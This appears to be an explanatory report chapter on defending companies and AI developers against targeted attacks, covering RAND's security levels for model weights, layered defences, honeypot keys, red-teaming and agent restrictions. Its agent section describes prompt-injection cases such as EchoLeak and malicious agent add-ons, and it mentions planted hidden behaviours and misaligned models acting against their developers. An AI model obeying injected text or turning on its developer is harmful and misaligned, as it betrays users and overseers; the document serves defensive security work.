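Suppose the rental firm starts with a 60% chance of having some well-known weakness, such as an open port or a gateway with a published flaw, and its scanners detect 95% of these. A clean result reduces the chance to about 7%. Suppose it also has a 60% chance of having an unknown flaw or a design error, and the scanners detect only 5% of those. The same clean result reduces that chance only to about 59%. The figures are invented, but a large difference between the two detection rates is realistic.

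A clean result from the first group is valuable because opportunistic attackers look for much the same weaknesses. If the firm has scanned all its addresses recently and found nothing, an attacker's scanner will probably find nothing either. The absence of these weaknesses also makes a targeted attack harder, since even skilled attackers try the easy routes first.

A clean scan result soon goes out of date. New flaws appear every day, and the Vite exploit took less than a week. Companies therefore need to repeat exposure and dependency scans daily, or at least whenever something changes, and check that the scans still cover every machine. A scanner that can no longer log in or download its vulnerability database may also report no problems.

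A clean scan is much weaker evidence against weaknesses that aren't in any database or that come from the system's design. Even if every package at the rental firm were up to date and all of the scanner's stored attack prompts failed, a fraudster might still get the agent to redirect an excavator. No scanner would report this as a flaw, because changing delivery addresses is part of the agent's job.

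## What targeted attacks require beyond the baseline

Baseline controls stop most scanners, but an attacker who has chosen one company keeps looking for another way in. The company therefore needs barriers that hold when others fail, and a way to detect an intruder who is already inside.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, each according to the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

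| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experts making completely untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multi-factor login, regular updates, access limits and logs for the weights |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing, a response team on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Background checks, no direct reading of the weights, two-person approval, two independent layers |
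| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Physically separate storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice applied thoroughly. At SL2, a company installs security updates within 7 days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems, and its security team sends staff fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training. RAND's main concern at this level is blind spots, such as a forgotten copy of the weights. RAND also considers insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system, but SL2 doesn't cover them, and an engineer with a valid account and a security key would pass every login check.

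At SL3, a company has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it doesn't expect, so it removes as many routes to the weights as it can. Researchers can no longer read the weights directly. They might use an interface that runs the model and returns only its answers, or work in a room with no network connection where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. RAND also wants a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger.

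At SL4, a company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. For example, a low-capacity cable limits how fast data can leave, whatever an intruder does to the software. Chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area (confidential computing). Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve one overnight. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements.

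SL5 affects almost everything the company does. The company builds its own software or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source, and senior staff have bodyguards. If somebody loses an encryption key, the data it protects cannot be recovered. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a system that has stopped working.

RAND's levels cover copying weights but not altering them. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes corresponding SL4 and SL5 protections against tampering, and recommends that NIST write voluntary security standards for leading AI developers. Tampering needs its own protections because an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without getting a terabyte of data out of the building, so output limits won't stop them.

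### How much extra layers help

RAND calls security layers independent if each should hold even when all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. Higher security levels need more layers because they are meant to stop attackers who have more zero-days.

Suppose an attacker has probability p of passing each of k independent layers. One attempt passes all of them with probability p^k, so the chance of at least one breach in n attempts is

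1 − (1 − p^k)^n

The table uses p = 0.1 and n = 100. These values are invented, since RAND doesn't estimate them.

| Independent layers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

A weakness that all the layers share removes most of this benefit. Suppose one administrator's account can switch off all four layers, and each attempt has a 1% chance of capturing it. The chance of a breach in 100 attempts rises from 1% to 64%, about the same as with two layers that don't share this weakness. Four more layers under the same account would lower it only to 63%.

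Companies can avoid some shared weaknesses by buying from different suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. If one device has a flaw, the other still protects the link, unless both contain the same faulty component or one person manages both.

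The formula also holds only if the attacker has to start again after every failure. An intruder who passes the first layer unnoticed may be able to stay there and work on the second. Such an intruder needs about 40 tries on average to pass four layers, instead of 10,000, and has a 99% chance of doing it within 100. If each failed try has a one in five chance of getting the intruder noticed and removed, the chance of passing all four layers is only 1.6%, so layers give far more protection when someone is watching them.

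### Planted credentials and expert testing

A company can improve its chances of noticing an intruder by planting false passwords and keys. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of theft. Suppose a gateway's settings contain 18 real keys and two false ones, and an intruder tries ten of the 20 at random. The chance of using at least one false key is 76%. A program that tries every key will trigger an alert, so an alert reveals a theft but doesn't show that it was targeted. An insider who knows which keys are real can avoid the false ones.

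The fake keys that Hammouchi and Lenzini planted caught nobody in eight weeks, but they were on a public decoy. An intruder has less reason to suspect a fake key on a real gateway, where it is stored among genuine secrets.

At SL3, RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can use. Most staff shouldn't know about such honeypots. Many of RAND's experts think honeypots are ineffective, and an elaborate fake server may not be worth the effort. A fake key takes minutes to plant, so it can be worth planting even if few intruders fall for it, provided somebody responds to the alert it triggers.

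Expert red-teamers look for attack routes that a scanner would miss. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login. The team gets these advantages because a targeted attacker may have spent more time studying the system than its developers did, and an insider already has a login. At SL4, the testers also need experience with foreign intelligence services. A program inside the protected network constantly attempts to connect to the internet, to check that the network is still isolated.

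The testers should attack the actual deployment, including its suppliers' software. Cathedral's agents failed to break into Anthropic's software but got in through other companies' products. A test limited to the model or Anthropic's code would have missed that route.

AI can now do some of this testing. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its bug bounty programme. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. It attacked filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, so the results are only weak evidence of how well AI can break into a network. But they suggest that companies will be able to repeat some expert tests after every change instead of once a year.

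### Access and output limits

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but agreed less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would make staff less productive or change how they work together, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely.

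Experts disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with limited output. A better interface makes the dispute less important, because researchers who can do their work through it don't need direct access.

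The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought this would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A thief with one account would need 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model, but a thief with all 50 would need only 20 months. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, copying only 4 bits of each would cut that to five months, and the less precise copy might still work well. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size.

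These quotas also conflict with RAND's suggestion that total output stay below 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes, while 50 full quotas total 600 gigabytes. A company would have to choose the stricter limit or accept that a group of compromised accounts could take most of the model in a year. RAND acknowledges that output limits protect small models poorly.

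### Dividing up research secrets

Output limits can't protect a research idea that fits into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) define a separate set of five levels for research secrets. The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that each person can reach only what their work requires, and few people know everything. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. It can then choose a different level for its secrets, such as level 2 when its weights are at level 4.

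The secrets are valuable because better methods save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. A thief who stole a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 26% if 300 people know the secret and 1% if only ten do. Dividing a training recipe among several teams also means that one leak reveals only part of it. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, so restricting access will help less if the executives most likely to leak can still see every part.

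Compartmentalisation starts at level 2 and becomes stricter at each level. Level 3 adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and network segmentation. At levels 4 and 5, the company may need shielded buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to hurt productivity more than the equivalent levels for weights, because they restrict everyday conversations. A team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them.

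### Restricting an AI agent

An AI agent needs restrictions too, because an attacker who controls it can use all its access. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, the security firm Koi.ai found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons. The malicious skills gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach.

Prompt injection can have the same effect without any add-on. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences tested. A company should therefore assume that a persistent attacker will sometimes get its agent to obey hostile text, but it can still limit the resulting damage.

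The simplest measure is to reduce what the agent can reach while it reads text from outsiders. EchoLeak worked because Copilot read a stranger's email, had access to company documents and could cause a browser to load an image from the web. The attack would have failed if any one of these had been missing. The machinery-rental firm's agent should therefore have only the customer's own rights and, once it has opened an email, no way of contacting other websites. Both limits should stay in place until the agent starts a new session that doesn't contain the email.

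The firm can also separate reading from acting. One model reads the email but has no tools. It fills in a form with a booking number, a date and an address. An ordinary program then passes the form to the booking system only if the booking belongs to the sender. A hidden instruction to export the customer list would not be passed on, because the form has no field for it. If the form had a "notes" field that a second model read, the instruction could still reach that model.

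This design doesn't stop a fraudster from requesting a false delivery address, since the form is meant to accept addresses. A person therefore has to approve actions that could do serious harm. That person needs to see the action itself, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. When staff phone about a new address, they should use the number in the firm's records, not one from the email. The firm should reserve these checks for serious actions, since staff who have to approve everything tend to stop checking carefully.

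A model might also act against the company that develops it without any outside attacker, which gives AI developers a further reason to limit agents. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as insider threats, although their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends restricting what models can access inside the company, separating internal systems from one another, and reviewing code to prevent sabotage.

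### Progress towards SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. By late 2026 a draft standard and some prototypes existed. The task force behind the draft wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

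The draft's design has a network with no outside connections, containing separate enclaves for the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building. If staff need to move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows, they must carry it on encrypted drives. This rule might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

Current chips are another obstacle. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, which an intruder might control, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anybody can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether a long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state.

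SL5 may come too late for the models that need it most. The task force's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present path probably won't reach SL5 before AI research is automated. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up such research as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target date.

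In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments to measure the effect on productivity and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It considered the project's goal broadly achieved. But the original goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, also called for physical security to match, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not focused on this.

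### What developers promise to stop

Developers promise much less than SL5 in their published standards. Anthropic's main standard, ASL-3, aims for high protection against most attackers who try to steal weights. The company first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024 included dividing up access, requiring approval by several people, and using fake weights and outside red teams.

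That same May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. The only insiders it had previously excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. The standard also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of it in this respect.

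Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections. For more dangerous models, its 2026 policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry recommendations include security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could help expert teams build weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and for models that automate research. Developers of models that automate research would also need controls that even their chief executives couldn't bypass.

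Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to promise a pause if it couldn't implement the required protections. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because falling behind less careful developers would also harm safety. This may be a good reason not to stop development, but it leaves the weights no better protected against a state attacker.

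SL4 may also be too low for a model that automates research. Anthropic recommends ensuring that even attackers backed by leading states would gain little from stealing such a model. Leading states would probably make stealing it a top priority, and RAND designed SL5 for operations of that kind. Anthropic does say that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

Google DeepMind appears to have planned a lower level, SL2, for one class of dangerous models, according to the think tank IFP. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, but it isn't designed to stop insiders, criminal syndicates or states. IFP recommends developing the tools for SL5 now, even if some go unused at first, because developers can't build them quickly in an emergency.

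### When the baseline is enough

Most firms have no use for SL3 or above. RAND's levels don't apply to weights that anyone can download. The minimum SL3 security team of two dozen people would be 12% of the rental firm's staff. RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms rather than build their own protections, which are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

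A firm can decide whether to buy a security measure by comparing its cost with the loss it would prevent. Suppose stronger monitoring costs 200,000 dollars a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious theft from 4% to 1%. If the theft would cost the firm 500,000 dollars, the monitoring saves 15,000 dollars a year on average and isn't worth buying. For an AI developer that would lose 100 million dollars, the same monitoring saves an average of 3 million dollars a year and is worth buying.

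Almost any firm can afford some protections against targeted attacks. The rental firm can limit its agent's access, phone customers about new addresses and plant a false key in its gateway. It might also pay an outside expert to spend a few days looking for ways to misuse the agent.

A firm should finish the basic measures first, then go further if it holds an asset that others can't download, keeps many customers' keys or documents, or finds signs that somebody is studying it. Sometimes it can avoid holding the asset. If the rental firm wanted to test another company's unreleased model, for instance, it could ask the developer to keep the weights and provide access over the internet.
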